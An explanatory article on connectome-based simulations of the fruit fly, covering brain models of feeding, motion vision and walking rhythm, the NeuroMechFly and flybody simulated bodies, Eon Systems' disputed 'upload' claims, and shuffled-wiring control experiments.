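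Neither percentage measures how closely the model resembles a fly. A model could score 91% on these tests and be useless for predicting walking, flying or learning, since the tests cover feeding and antennal grooming and mostly check whether a particular neuron will respond or is needed for the behavior.

Some of the errors have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and acts on another inhibitory neuron, so in a fly it may work by silencing that neuron, which in the model is already inactive. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but had too little effect in the model. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves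 out.

Changing the strength of all synapses by 30% lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 85% or 88%, depending on the direction of the change. Whether glutamate excites or inhibits neurons mattered more. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

Others can reproduce the basic result. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the same equations on FlyWire with different software and got 66.5 spikes a second from MN9 for a sugar input of 100, against 67.0 in the original. On BANC, MN9 responded only about half as strongly at the same 0.275 mV per synapse. For MaleCNS, Muñoz Arias used 0.18 mV because higher values made too much of the network active. MaleCNS has about three times as many recorded synapses as BANC, so this constant probably compensates in part for how many synapses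 the software finds in each map, and it should not be read as a measurement of what one synapse does in a fly.

### Training the missing values

Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's pathways for detecting motion, which lie in a part of the brain with an unusually regular layout. A fly's eye has several hundred facets, each with a column of neurons behind it, and many of the same cell types recur from column to column. The researchers pieced together the wiring of a few columns from older, partial maps and copied it across 721 columns. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

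Many neurons in this part of the brain pass on smoothly changing signals instead of spikes, so the equation differs from the one for feeding:

*τ* d*V*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*V*<sub>i</sub> + *V*<sub>rest</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *α σ N* f(*V*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *σ* is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition. The function *f* is zero when the sending neuron's voltage is low and increases linearly at higher voltages. Photoreceptors have an extra term for the light that falls on them.

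The researchers fixed *N* and *σ* and left the other values open. Each cell type has its own time constant *τ* and resting voltage *V*<sub>rest</sub>, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse, *α*. That makes 734 unknown numbers. A network of the same size with no wiring data, in which any neuron could connect to any other, would have more than two billion.

They found the 734 values by training the model on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of the image moves. A small additional network, the decoder, converted the activity of the later neurons into an estimate. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the modelled fly neurons had to compare the present image with an earlier one, as detecting motion requires. After each batch of clips, the training program slightly adjusted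 the 734 values and the decoder to reduce the error, without using any recordings from neurons.

The researchers trained 50 such models and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that did best on the film clips was right for 30. In real flies, the T4 family of cells detects the motion of bright edges, and the T5 family detects the motion of dark ones. The models reproduced this and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into T4 and T5 do not detect motion themselves.

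In the best models, the T4 cells that prefer upward motion receive fast excitation from the centre of their patch of the image and slower inhibition from above it. An edge moving up reaches the excitatory inputs first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the inhibitory inputs first, so the slower inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments on flies support this explanation.

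To test how much the training contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues made a set of models with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns. These models still predicted well which cells respond more to brightening and which to dimming, so that preference follows mostly from the wiring and the signs of the connections. But they predicted poorly which cells detect motion and in which direction. Training alone was not enough either, since models given only which cell types connect to each other, without the detailed wiring between cells, did badly even after training.

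The trained models also differed from each other, even though their wiring was identical. The T4 cells that should prefer upward motion did so in one group of models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the film clips were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so a model could have its motion detectors backwards and perform almost as well. In the second group, two neurons that feed into T4 were also reversed, with Mi4 preferring dimming and Mi9 preferring brightening, the opposite of their preferences in flies.

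### A walking rhythm from random values

Motion vision is a good test case because biologists have already recorded from many of its neurons. John Tuthill, a senior author on the nerve-cord study, says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models make predictions about simple functions that people already understood from recordings. His own group looked for the circuit that produces the rhythm of walking, which nobody had identified in any animal.

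Biologists call such a circuit a central pattern generator. It turns a steady command into a repeating output without needing a rhythmic signal from the senses or the brain. The worm model by Gleeson and colleagues crawled because the researchers fed in regular pulses. Pugliese and colleagues gave their fly model only a constant input, so any rhythm had to come from the network.

They used a map of a male fly's nerve cord and kept the 4,604 neurons most relevant to the front legs, which included 1,318 descending neurons, the cells that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and 144 motor neurons. Because some neurons in the nerve cord do not spike, they modelled each neuron's firing rate *r* instead of its individual spikes:

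*τ* d*r*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = F(*I*<sub>i</sub> + *b* Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub>) − *r*<sub>i</sub>

*I* is the command from outside, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the signed synapse count from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *b* is a constant that scales all the synapses. The function F stays at zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises and levels off at a maximum rate. Each neuron has four unknown properties: its time constant, its threshold, how steeply it responds, and its maximum rate. For every run, the researchers drew all 18,416 values at random from ranges plausible for fly neurons. If a result appears in most runs, it does not depend on guessing particular values correctly.

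They activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time, with 16 sets of random values for each, and scored how rhythmic the leg motor neurons became on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 37 averaged more than 0.5. One of these, DNg100, was already known to make even headless flies walk when activated with light. In the model, stronger activation of DNg100 produced a faster rhythm. When the researchers tested this in headless flies on a floating ball, the flies stepped faster under brighter light, although the two highest light levels gave no clear difference. The researchers also used the model to identify another type, DNb08, and activating it in flies produced rhythmic leg movements.

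Next, they looked for the smallest circuit that could keep the rhythm going. A program silenced one neuron at a time, kept it silent if the rhythm survived and restored it if the rhythm stopped, until it could remove nothing more. In 636 of 1,024 attempts this ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory ones, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory one, I1. They produce the rhythm as follows:

1. DNg100 excites E1, and E1 excites E2.
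2. E2 excites I1.
3. After a short delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2, and they fall quiet.
4. I1 gets no direct input from DNg100, so without E2 it falls quiet too. E1 can then respond to the command again, and the cycle restarts.

In a female fly's nerve cord, the same procedure usually ended with four neurons. These again included E1 and E2, along with a different inhibitory neuron and a third excitatory one. The procedure led to E1 and E2 in two animals and with many sets of random values, which is good evidence that these cells matter in the network. Showing that they generate the rhythm in the animal would require an experiment that silences them in walking flies.

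The model's rhythm was also about as fast as real stepping, but this is weaker evidence because the speed depends on the range of time constants the researchers chose. Muscles that move the left front leg in opposite directions alternated, as they should. The left and right legs had no consistent timing relative to each other, possibly because the model had no feedback from the legs.

Whether a simulated fly can produce a stepping rhythm also depends partly on the equations used to represent its neurons. Muñoz Arias ran the leg circuits of BANC and MaleCNS with spiking neurons of the kind used for the feeding model, and at most 5% of 4,320 runs showed a rhythm. With the same connectomes and a rate model like the one by Pugliese and colleagues, about five of the six leg circuits oscillated in MaleCNS and three in BANC.

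### When does wiring determine activity?

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar study this problem in general in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They start with an artificial network, the teacher, that stands in for a real brain. A second network, the student, has the same connections, but its neurons and synapses have different properties. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. Because they know everything about the teacher, they can check whether the trained student works the same way as the teacher or does the task in a different way.

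Often the student does the task in a different way from the teacher, because many patterns of activity are compatible with one wiring diagram and one task, as with the backwards motion detectors in the visual model. In these networks, if the student must also match the measured activity of some of the teacher's neurons, its activity comes to match the teacher's in unrecorded neurons too. According to a seminar abstract on the work posted by World Wide (2024), recording "a small subset of neurons" is enough, and the theory can rank which ones to record first.

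For example, Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions of their visual model in which one type of T4 cell preferred the correct direction. Those versions also had the correct responses for Mi4 and Mi9 cells, so measuring one cell type was enough to determine how two others behaved in the model.

The number of connections also matters. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test with small artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, retrained the unknown values and compared the copy's activity with the original's. The correlation was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. This is encouraging for fly models, because a fly's brain has far fewer than 10% of its possible connections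 and synapse counts give some idea of their strength. However, signals in the digit networks travel only forwards, while a fly's brain has many loops, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the ambiguity in networks with loops.

The teacher and student networks also follow the same kind of equations and differ only in their values. A fly's neurons may not follow the modeller's equations at all. In that case, recording a few neurons can show that the model is wrong, but adjusting its values may not fix it.

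## How is a model brain connected to a simulated body?

Software connects a model brain to a simulated body by turning spikes in the model's motor neurons into forces on the body. Researchers have built two detailed simulated bodies of the adult fruit fly, NeuroMechFly and flybody. Each is a jointed shell with sensors and motors but no connectome, and the user has to supply a controller, which can be a few hand-written rules, a trained neural network, or a brain model like the one by Shiu and colleagues.

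### Two fly bodies

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built NeuroMechFly by setting a female fly in resin, scanning it with X-rays, dividing the scan into 65 segments and joining them where a real fly's body bends. They released the first version in 2022. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) added eyes, a sense of smell, sticky feet and rough ground to walk on.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, introduced flybody, a simulated fruit fly body. They took a female fly apart, dissolved the soft tissue, bleached the shell and stained it with a dye that binds to chitin, the shell's main material. They then captured the shape of each part with a confocal microscope, which images a sample one thin layer at a time. To find the mass of the parts, they weighed 52 flies in two batches, removing the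 wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn. The finished model is 3 millimetres long and has a mass of just under a milligram.

| | NeuroMechFly v2 | flybody |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | X-ray microtomography | Confocal microscopy |
| Joints | 87 independent joints | 66 joints that allow 102 separate movements |
| Each eye | 721 facets | 32 × 32 pixels |
| Smell | Sensors on the antennae and mouthparts | None |
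| Flight | Not implemented | Implemented |
| Walking controller | Oscillators that replay recorded steps | Neural network trained to imitate filmed flies |

Both bodies run in MuJoCo, a free physics engine. At each time step, MuJoCo adds up the forces on every body part, including gravity, contact with the ground and the turning force at each joint. It then calculates how the parts accelerate and moves them a tiny distance. It also supplies readings for the simulated senses, such as joint angles, foot contact with the ground, and images from cameras in the eyes.

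In flybody, friction holds a foot in place as long as the force pushing it along the surface is no greater than the force pressing it onto the surface. Without adhesion, a fly standing on a slope would therefore start to slide at 45 degrees. Real flies walk on walls and ceilings because their feet stick, and flybody and NeuroMechFly both imitate this with an extra force that presses the foot onto the surface. In flybody this force can reach one body weight per leg, just enough for a single leg to keep the fly from sliding down a vertical wall. When Wang-Chen and colleagues turned adhesion off in NeuroMechFly, the walking fly slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees. With adhesion, it could sometimes climb surfaces tilted past vertical.

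Simulating flight also requires a model of the air, but computing the real flow around a flapping wing would be very slow. Vaxenburg and colleagues instead treat each wing as a thin ellipsoid and calculate its lift and drag from its current movement, without tracking how the air swirls. They then made the wings repeat the recorded wingbeat of a hovering fly and adjusted the air forces until lift roughly balanced weight. The model's ability to stay in the air is therefore partly built in, but it still flew well when the researchers changed the main coefficients by 20%. On a single processor core, 0.01 seconds of flight takes about 0.42 seconds to compute, and the same amount of walking takes 0.07 seconds.

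### Oscillators and a recorded step

A walking fly has to coordinate at least seven movements in each of its six legs. NeuroMechFly's walking controller reduces this to two numbers, one for the left legs and one for the right.

The shape of each simulated step comes from a real fly. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a fly walking through a narrow corridor, marked its joints by hand in 0.3 seconds of video and extracted 16 steps. They discarded seven in which the leg did not end close enough to where it began. They then chose one step each for the front, middle and hind legs from the rest, using the combination that carried the simulated fly furthest forward with the least sideways drift.

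The controller decides when each leg plays its recorded step and how large the step is. Each leg has an oscillator, adapted from a model of walking salamanders. In their usual form, such oscillators follow two equations:

d*θ*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = 2π*ν*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> sin(*θ*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub> − *φ*<sub>ij</sub>)

d*r*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub> (*R*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>)

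The phase *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the point that leg *i* has reached in its step, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the size of the step. Alone, each leg would step at its own frequency *ν*<sub>i</sub>. The sum coordinates the legs, where *φ*<sub>ij</sub> is how far leg *j* should be ahead of leg *i*, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly leg *j* affects leg *i*. If leg *j* is slightly too far ahead, the sine is positive and leg *i* speeds up, and if the gap is slightly too small, leg *i* slows down. Once all the gaps are right, the sines are zero and the legs keep stepping in the same pattern. The researchers chose the gaps to produce a tripod gait, in which the front and hind legs on one side move together with the middle leg on the other. The second equation brings the step size smoothly to its target *R*<sub>i</sub> at a rate set by *a*<sub>i</sub>.

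To steer, the controller applies a command *d* to the legs on each side:

*R*<sub>i</sub> = |*d*|, and *ν*<sub>i</sub> changes sign if *d* is negative

The fly walks straight when the command *d* is positive and equal on both sides. If *d* is 0.4 on the left and 1.2 on the right, the right legs take larger steps and the fly turns left. A negative value on the left reverses the left legs' steps, which turns the fly almost on the spot. Real flies also make their sharpest turns by stepping backwards with the inner legs.

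The oscillators cannot respond to the ground, so Wang-Chen and colleagues added two corrective rules. If a foot reaches more than 0.05 millimetres lower than the third most extended leg, it has probably gone into a gap, and the controller lifts it out. If a leg hits something while swinging forward, the controller raises it higher to clear the obstacle. They compared this hybrid controller with the oscillators alone and with a third controller that had no oscillators and started each step according to what the neighbouring legs were doing. They ran each controller 20 times on four kinds of ground. The hybrid and the plain oscillators were fastest on flat ground. On rough ground, the hybrid stayed fast but the plain oscillators performed poorly.

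The researchers call *d* a descending signal because it does the job of the descending neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Any source can supply this signal. In one test, the simulated fly navigated to an attractive odour using a short formula that compared the smells on its left and right.

### Learning to walk from film

Vaxenburg and colleagues trained their walking controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase its reward. The controller is a neural network with 286 inputs, mostly about the position and movement of the body's parts, and 59 outputs, which drive the legs, feet, head and abdomen. The inputs include a steering command that specifies how far the body should move and turn next. The reward was highest when the model followed a filmed fly's path and moved its legs as the fly did.

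The films, shot from above a group of walking flies, provided about 80 minutes of usable movement. They couldn't show how high the flies lifted their feet, so the researchers estimated the height from a separate side view and made every leg swing follow a smooth arc. Training took about a billion simulated time steps.

The median error in the model's orientation was 4 degrees on paths that the researchers had kept out of the training. The model kept an average of 3.1 of its six feet on the ground at 4 centimetres per second and 3.9 at 1 centimetre per second, which closely matches real flies. Because the reward included leg movements, this match mainly shows that the training worked. The model still differed from real flies in some details, such as changing the stride of its front legs more on left turns than on right turns.

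For flight, the model's wings repeat a fixed wingbeat taken from a real fly, and a trained network adds small corrections. The films used for training showed *Drosophila hydei*, a larger relative of the modelled species. The reward depended on the body's path and tilt, not on matching the filmed wings, although the program discouraged large departures from the fixed wingbeat. The model still turned using the same kind of small difference between its left and right wings as real flies. This is better evidence for the simulated physics than the walking results, because the network was never given the filmed wing movements to copy. However, real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, while the model changed it by about 10 at most.

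Vaxenburg and colleagues say their networks have a role similar to that of the ventral nerve cord but are not meant as exact models of it. They also warn against treating the signals sent to the joints as biologically meaningful. Most of these signals specify a target angle, which is not how muscles work.

### One cycle of Eon's fly

Wang-Chen and colleagues connected a connectome-based model to NeuroMechFly before Eon did. They fed images from the simulated eyes into the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which has one column for each of the 721 facets. A separate network used the activity of 34 of the model's cell types to locate another fly, and the controller steered towards it. The network and controller were ordinary software, so the connectome shaped only how the simulated fly processed images. On flat ground, the simulated fly followed the other fly in all 11 trials. On rough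 ground, most trials failed unless the controller also held the head steady.

Eon's fly uses the same body and visual model and adds the spiking brain model by Shiu and colleagues. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The software checks what the body is touching. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons. Imaginary dust, which builds up on the fly, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
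2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from these neurons through the network.
3. The software reads the activity of a few selected output neurons.
4. Controllers turn that activity into movements of the joints, and MuJoCo simulates the body for 15 milliseconds.
5. The fly is now in a slightly different position and may be touching something else, which determines the input to the next cycle.

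This is a closed loop, which OpenWorm's simulation still lacked in February 2026. Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, but the feeding output is MN9, the motor neuron that Shiu and colleagues used in their tests.

| What the fly does | What activates the brain model | Which neurons the software reads |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Taste | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Changes its walking speed | Taste | oDN1 |
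| Cleans its antennae | Imaginary dust | Antennal descending neurons such as aDN1 |
| Eats | Sugar | MN9 |

The 15-millisecond cycle limits what the loop can do. A spike in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, so a signal can cross at most eight synapses in one cycle. A descending neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in that time, so the software has to average over several cycles or steer by very few spikes. That may be good enough for walking, since one recorded step in NeuroMechFly lasts 135 milliseconds. But a flying fruit fly beats its wings about three times per cycle. Eon Systems acknowledges that the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

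### What the connectome did not supply

Eon's fly has no ventral nerve cord. In a real fly, descending neurons connect to circuits in the nerve cord that coordinate the legs. Eon instead used slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate how flies walk. The way the legs swing in the video therefore comes from the movements of real flies, not from the brain map.

Eon Systems compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict the fly's path. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which act in groups, and Eon reads only a handful of them.

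Someone also had to decide how the brain model's activity should translate into movement. If the left DNa02 neuron fires 40 times a second, the connectome does not determine whether the fly should turn at 50 degrees a second or 200. It also does not determine what firing rate a drop of sugar should produce at the input. Eon Systems says that it chose these mappings by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily". Many different values would probably get the fly to its food, because in a closed loop the fly can correct a turn that is too small by turning again. Reaching the food is therefore weak evidence that the chosen values are realistic.

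The software passed activity from the visual model into the matching neurons of the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it did not substantially influence the fly's behaviour. The fly found the food, which looks like banana slices in the video, by following invisible taste cues. Stimulating the neurons that detect approaching objects activated escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

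It is also unclear what makes the fly start walking. No neuron in the model by Shiu and colleagues fires until something stimulates it, so the fly would stand still without input. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an amateur's attempt to rebuild part of the demonstration on a laptop. Its writer first thought that the taste of sugar made the fly walk, but later concluded that Eon's simulation directly stimulates P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking. Eon's technical account does not mention P9, and the claim rests on this one attempt. If the claim is right, the signal to walk came from outside the brain model, like the current that Gleeson and colleagues injected into their worm's command neurons.

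When the same amateur stimulated the touch neurons of the antennae, the fly's front legs flailed in a way that looked nothing like grooming. The amateur suspected an error in the code that positioned the legs. Activity in the brain model can trigger grooming, but other software has to supply the movement itself.

The connectome did contribute the route from each stimulus to particular output neurons. Dust activates the neurons for grooming, and sugar activates MN9. Shiu and colleagues had already tested both routes in the model brain, without a simulated body, against real flies. Their tests did not cover steering or walking, so the simulated fly's approach to its food has less experimental support than its grooming or feeding.

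### The dispute over "upload"

Eon made much larger claims when it first showed the fly. It published a post called "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload" on 7 March 2026 and announced in another post a day later that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The technical account, which listed limitations, followed on 10 March. The Decoder reported that Eon wanted to copy real brains neuron by neuron and planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. It also reported that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which Shiu and colleagues had already described in 2024, but not the code connecting it to the body.

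Philip Shiu, the first author of that 2024 work and now Eon's head of engineering, later agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model", and said the company wanted to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

"Embodied model" is a better name than "digital twin", which engineers usually use for a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that they keep updating with measurements from that object. Eon's fly has no living counterpart, because the fly behind the FlyWire map died before anyone could image its brain. "Upload" is less accurate still. It suggests that everything the fly's brain could do now runs on a computer, but the brain model cannot learn and gives every neuron the same electrical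 properties.

The Transmitter also quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus and the last author of the flybody paper. He argues that a random network might also produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way. The article says Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, but Eon says it chose the mappings by hand. Both can be partly right, since Eon used trained walking controllers but manually set how the descending neurons affect them. Outsiders could not check which parts mattered without the missing code.

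### Muscles in place of controllers

A closer connection would send each motor neuron's signals to the muscle it controls in a real fly. Özdil, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* that earlier fly bodies, including NeuroMechFly and flybody, lacked realistic leg muscles. About 69 motor neurons control the roughly 19 muscles in a fly's leg. The researchers traced the muscles of the front leg in X-ray scans and modelled 12 of the 19 muscle groups. The scans showed where each muscle attaches but not all of its mechanical properties, so the researchers searched for values of the missing properties that let the simulated leg reproduce walking and grooming.

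To move the leg in MuJoCo, the researchers trained a neural network to activate the muscles so that the leg followed the recorded movements of real flies. This network is not based on a connectome. Vaxenburg and colleagues suggest that future models could match a body's sensors and motors to individual sensory and motor neurons in a connectome. To add muscles to the whole body, researchers would have to identify every muscle and where it attaches, simulate how muscles and tendons wrap around the joints, and find out how each muscle responds, ideally by recording muscle activity and movement together.

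With such a match, the connectome would determine which neurons can move a given muscle, and researchers would not have to choose a few descending neurons to steer the body. It would not determine how hard a muscle pulls for each spike, so researchers would still have to set many parameters through training. Recordings could help narrow these down, as they did in the artificial networks of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar.

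## How much of a simulated fly's behaviour comes from its wiring?

A simulated fly can walk realistically with a worm's connectome in place of its own. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built this hybrid as a warning about models that join a connectome to a body through a trained neural network. Other groups have replaced a model fly's wiring with shuffled copies, with and without training, to test which behaviours depend on the wiring.

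### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The hybrid combines the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, and the flybody model of a fruit fly. Signals pass through it in four steps:

1. The body's 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing.
2. Software mixes these readings at random and sends the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whatever each neuron detects in a real worm.
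3. Activity spreads through the worm network to its motor neurons.
4. A second neural network, the decoder, converts the motor neurons' activity into turning forces for 42 motors in the fly's legs.

The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make the legs follow the joint movements of real walking flies. They left the worm's neurons and synapses unchanged. The hybrid learned to walk with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. So when a trained network connects a connectome to a body, lifelike movement is poor evidence that the connectome works as it does in the animal.

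A fly's connectome might still contribute something if it were used in the same way. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not build one. A reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to test one, along with a shuffled worm connectome. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the hybrid suggests the same control for anyone who combines connectomes with deep learning.

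Two other reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have used circuits that generate rhythms. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Signals from the legs made the model neurons' activity rise and fall with each step, so the worm network did not need a rhythm of its own. The decoder may have worked mostly from a scrambled version of the signals about leg position. One of the two reviewers also doubted that a worm connectome could support visual navigation as easily as walking, and asked how the researchers would have recognized a bad model if they had used a fly connectome and had not known from the start that something was wrong.

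### Training with the fly's connectome

One way to test how much the wiring matters is to train null networks, which are copies of the model with shuffled wiring, the same way as the original. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* with FlyGM, a controller for flybody based on the FlyWire map.

FlyGM compresses the readings from the body, passes them to the brain's sensory neurons, spreads the activity along the connectome's connections, and converts the output neurons' activity into commands for the joints. The synapse counts and signs stay fixed. Training sets the input and output conversions, the activity-update rule shared by all neurons, and a set of adjustable numbers for each neuron. The model first learned to imitate flybody's existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning.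 FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so the trained output stage also has to perform the nerve cord's functions.

Jin and colleagues trained three alternatives to FlyGM in the same way. The first was a rewired connectome in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but was connected to different neurons. The second was a random graph that matched the connectome only in its total numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary layered neural network with more adjustable values than FlyGM. The table gives the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees.

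| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best in every condition and learned fastest. A fourth alternative, a spiking network without a connectome, never learned a usable gait. However, the rewired connectome kept its error below 14 degrees even in sharp turns, so in this model, training can produce reasonably accurate walking without the fly's real wiring.

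The advantage also seems to come from fairly general features of the wiring. Jin and colleagues count glutamate as excitatory, although it mostly inhibits in the fly's brain, so FlyGM probably has the wrong sign for many connections. A version with no signs or synapse counts, which kept only the pattern of which neurons connect, still beat the alternatives. Rewiring that pattern breaks up the brain's regions and its left-right symmetry as well as its individual circuits, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

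### An untrained brain and nerve cord

Training makes it hard to separate what the wiring contributes from what the model has learned. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training. They used the neuron equations and parameter values that Shiu and colleagues had used for the brain. They tested the network on its own, then in the NeuroMechFly body, and finally in that body with learning enabled in one group of synapses.

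For the tests outside the body, the researchers chose 15 pathways whose roles in real flies are known and wrote down in advance what would count as success. They also ran each test on a rewired copy of the network. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four gave partial or ambiguous results. The table shows some examples.

| Neurons stimulated | Effect in a real fly | Result in the model |
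|---|---|---|
| Sugar-sensing, on the proboscis | Extends the proboscis | Passed: MN9 fired |
| Bitter-sensing, together with sugar | Suppresses the extension | Passed: MN9 fired less |
| LPLC2, which detects approaching objects | Triggers escape | Passed: the giant fibre, an escape neuron, fired |
| DNg12 | Grooming with the front legs | Passed: mainly front-leg motor neurons fired |
| Giant fibre | Triggers the jump | Failed until the researchers added an electrical connection |
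| MDN | Walking backwards | Unclear: the model cannot represent the direction of the steps |
| Sugar-sensing, on the legs | Extends the proboscis | Failed: MN9 stayed silent |

Some of the passes were weak. MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, compared with about 93 times in the FlyWire model. Pathways that supplied at least about 2% of the target neuron's incoming synapses generally worked, and those that supplied 0.03% or less failed.

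The giant fibre failed for a different reason. In flies it connects to the jump motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which the connectome does not record, and its chemical synapses make up only 0.5% of that neuron's input. The researchers had to add the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side before the motor neuron responded.

Steering failed in a less obvious way. Stimulating the descending neuron DNa02 makes a real fly turn towards the stimulated side, because it shortens the strides of the legs there. In the model, it raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side. This met the researchers' criterion for a pass, but in the body the extra activity lengthened the strides and turned the fly the wrong way. The model's neurons are silent without input, so DNa02 had no leg activity to suppress. When the researchers gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 lowered the activity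 on its own side, but not quite enough to meet their threshold.

The same silence affects the central complex, which tracks the fly's heading. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 24 regions of the nervous system one at a time and recorded which others responded. Stimulating seven of them evoked no activity elsewhere. These seven included the noduli and the protocerebral bridge, which are parts of the central complex, and a group containing most of the complex's remaining neurons. In these three groups, 71% to 100% of the synapses onto other regions come from neurons that the model treats as inhibitory. Stimulating PFL3, a cell type that carries steering commands out of the central complex, did activate leg motor neurons, but on the same side as stimulating DNa02 did, so the fly would again turn away from the stimulated side.

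The model's smell circuits had the opposite problem and were too active. Each of two test odours activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom bodies, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The two odours activated largely the same cells, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The cause was a loop between two groups of neurons in the antennal lobe, the brain's first processing centre for smell. Minnick and colleagues brought the activity close to the natural range by reducing one class of synapses in this loop to 15% of their original strength. In real flies, these neurons excite their partners largely through gap junctions, which the model wrongly replaces with strong chemical synapses.

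### Finding food by smell

Minnick and colleagues then put the network, with its antennal lobe unadjusted, into the body and let it search for food. Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas, most of which had walls, for 20 seconds per arena. The arenas contained 32 odour sources in total. Flies with the real wiring reached 30.25 of them on average. The average was 5.80 with rewired copies of the network and 3.45 with the mushroom bodies disabled, compared with 2.20 for a random walk.

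The researchers conclude that navigation needs the real wiring. How much this means depends on two hand-written rules that connect the network to the body. One converts smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons. The other converts the network's activity into walking. NeuroMechFly's own controller supplies the stepping pattern, and the activity of the leg motor neurons sets the size of each leg's steps. To steer by smell, software compares the odour on the left and right of the head and shortens the steps on the side where it is stronger, multiplying them by

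1 − 0.8 |*e*| *v*

Here *e* depends on the difference in odour between the two sides and lies between −1 and 1. The valence, *v*, measures how attractive the odour is. It is the number of spikes in the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach minus the number in those that promote avoidance, all divided by a constant.

So the program works out where the odour is, and the connectome determines only how strongly the fly turns towards it. With the real wiring, the valence averaged 1.41. At the largest odour difference, the formula then gives −0.13, which the program raises to its minimum of 0.3, so the steps on the odour's side shrink to 30% of normal size. In the rewired flies, the valence averaged 0.11, and the same odour difference leaves those steps at 91%. The rewired flies could barely turn towards food, although the program still detected which side it was on.

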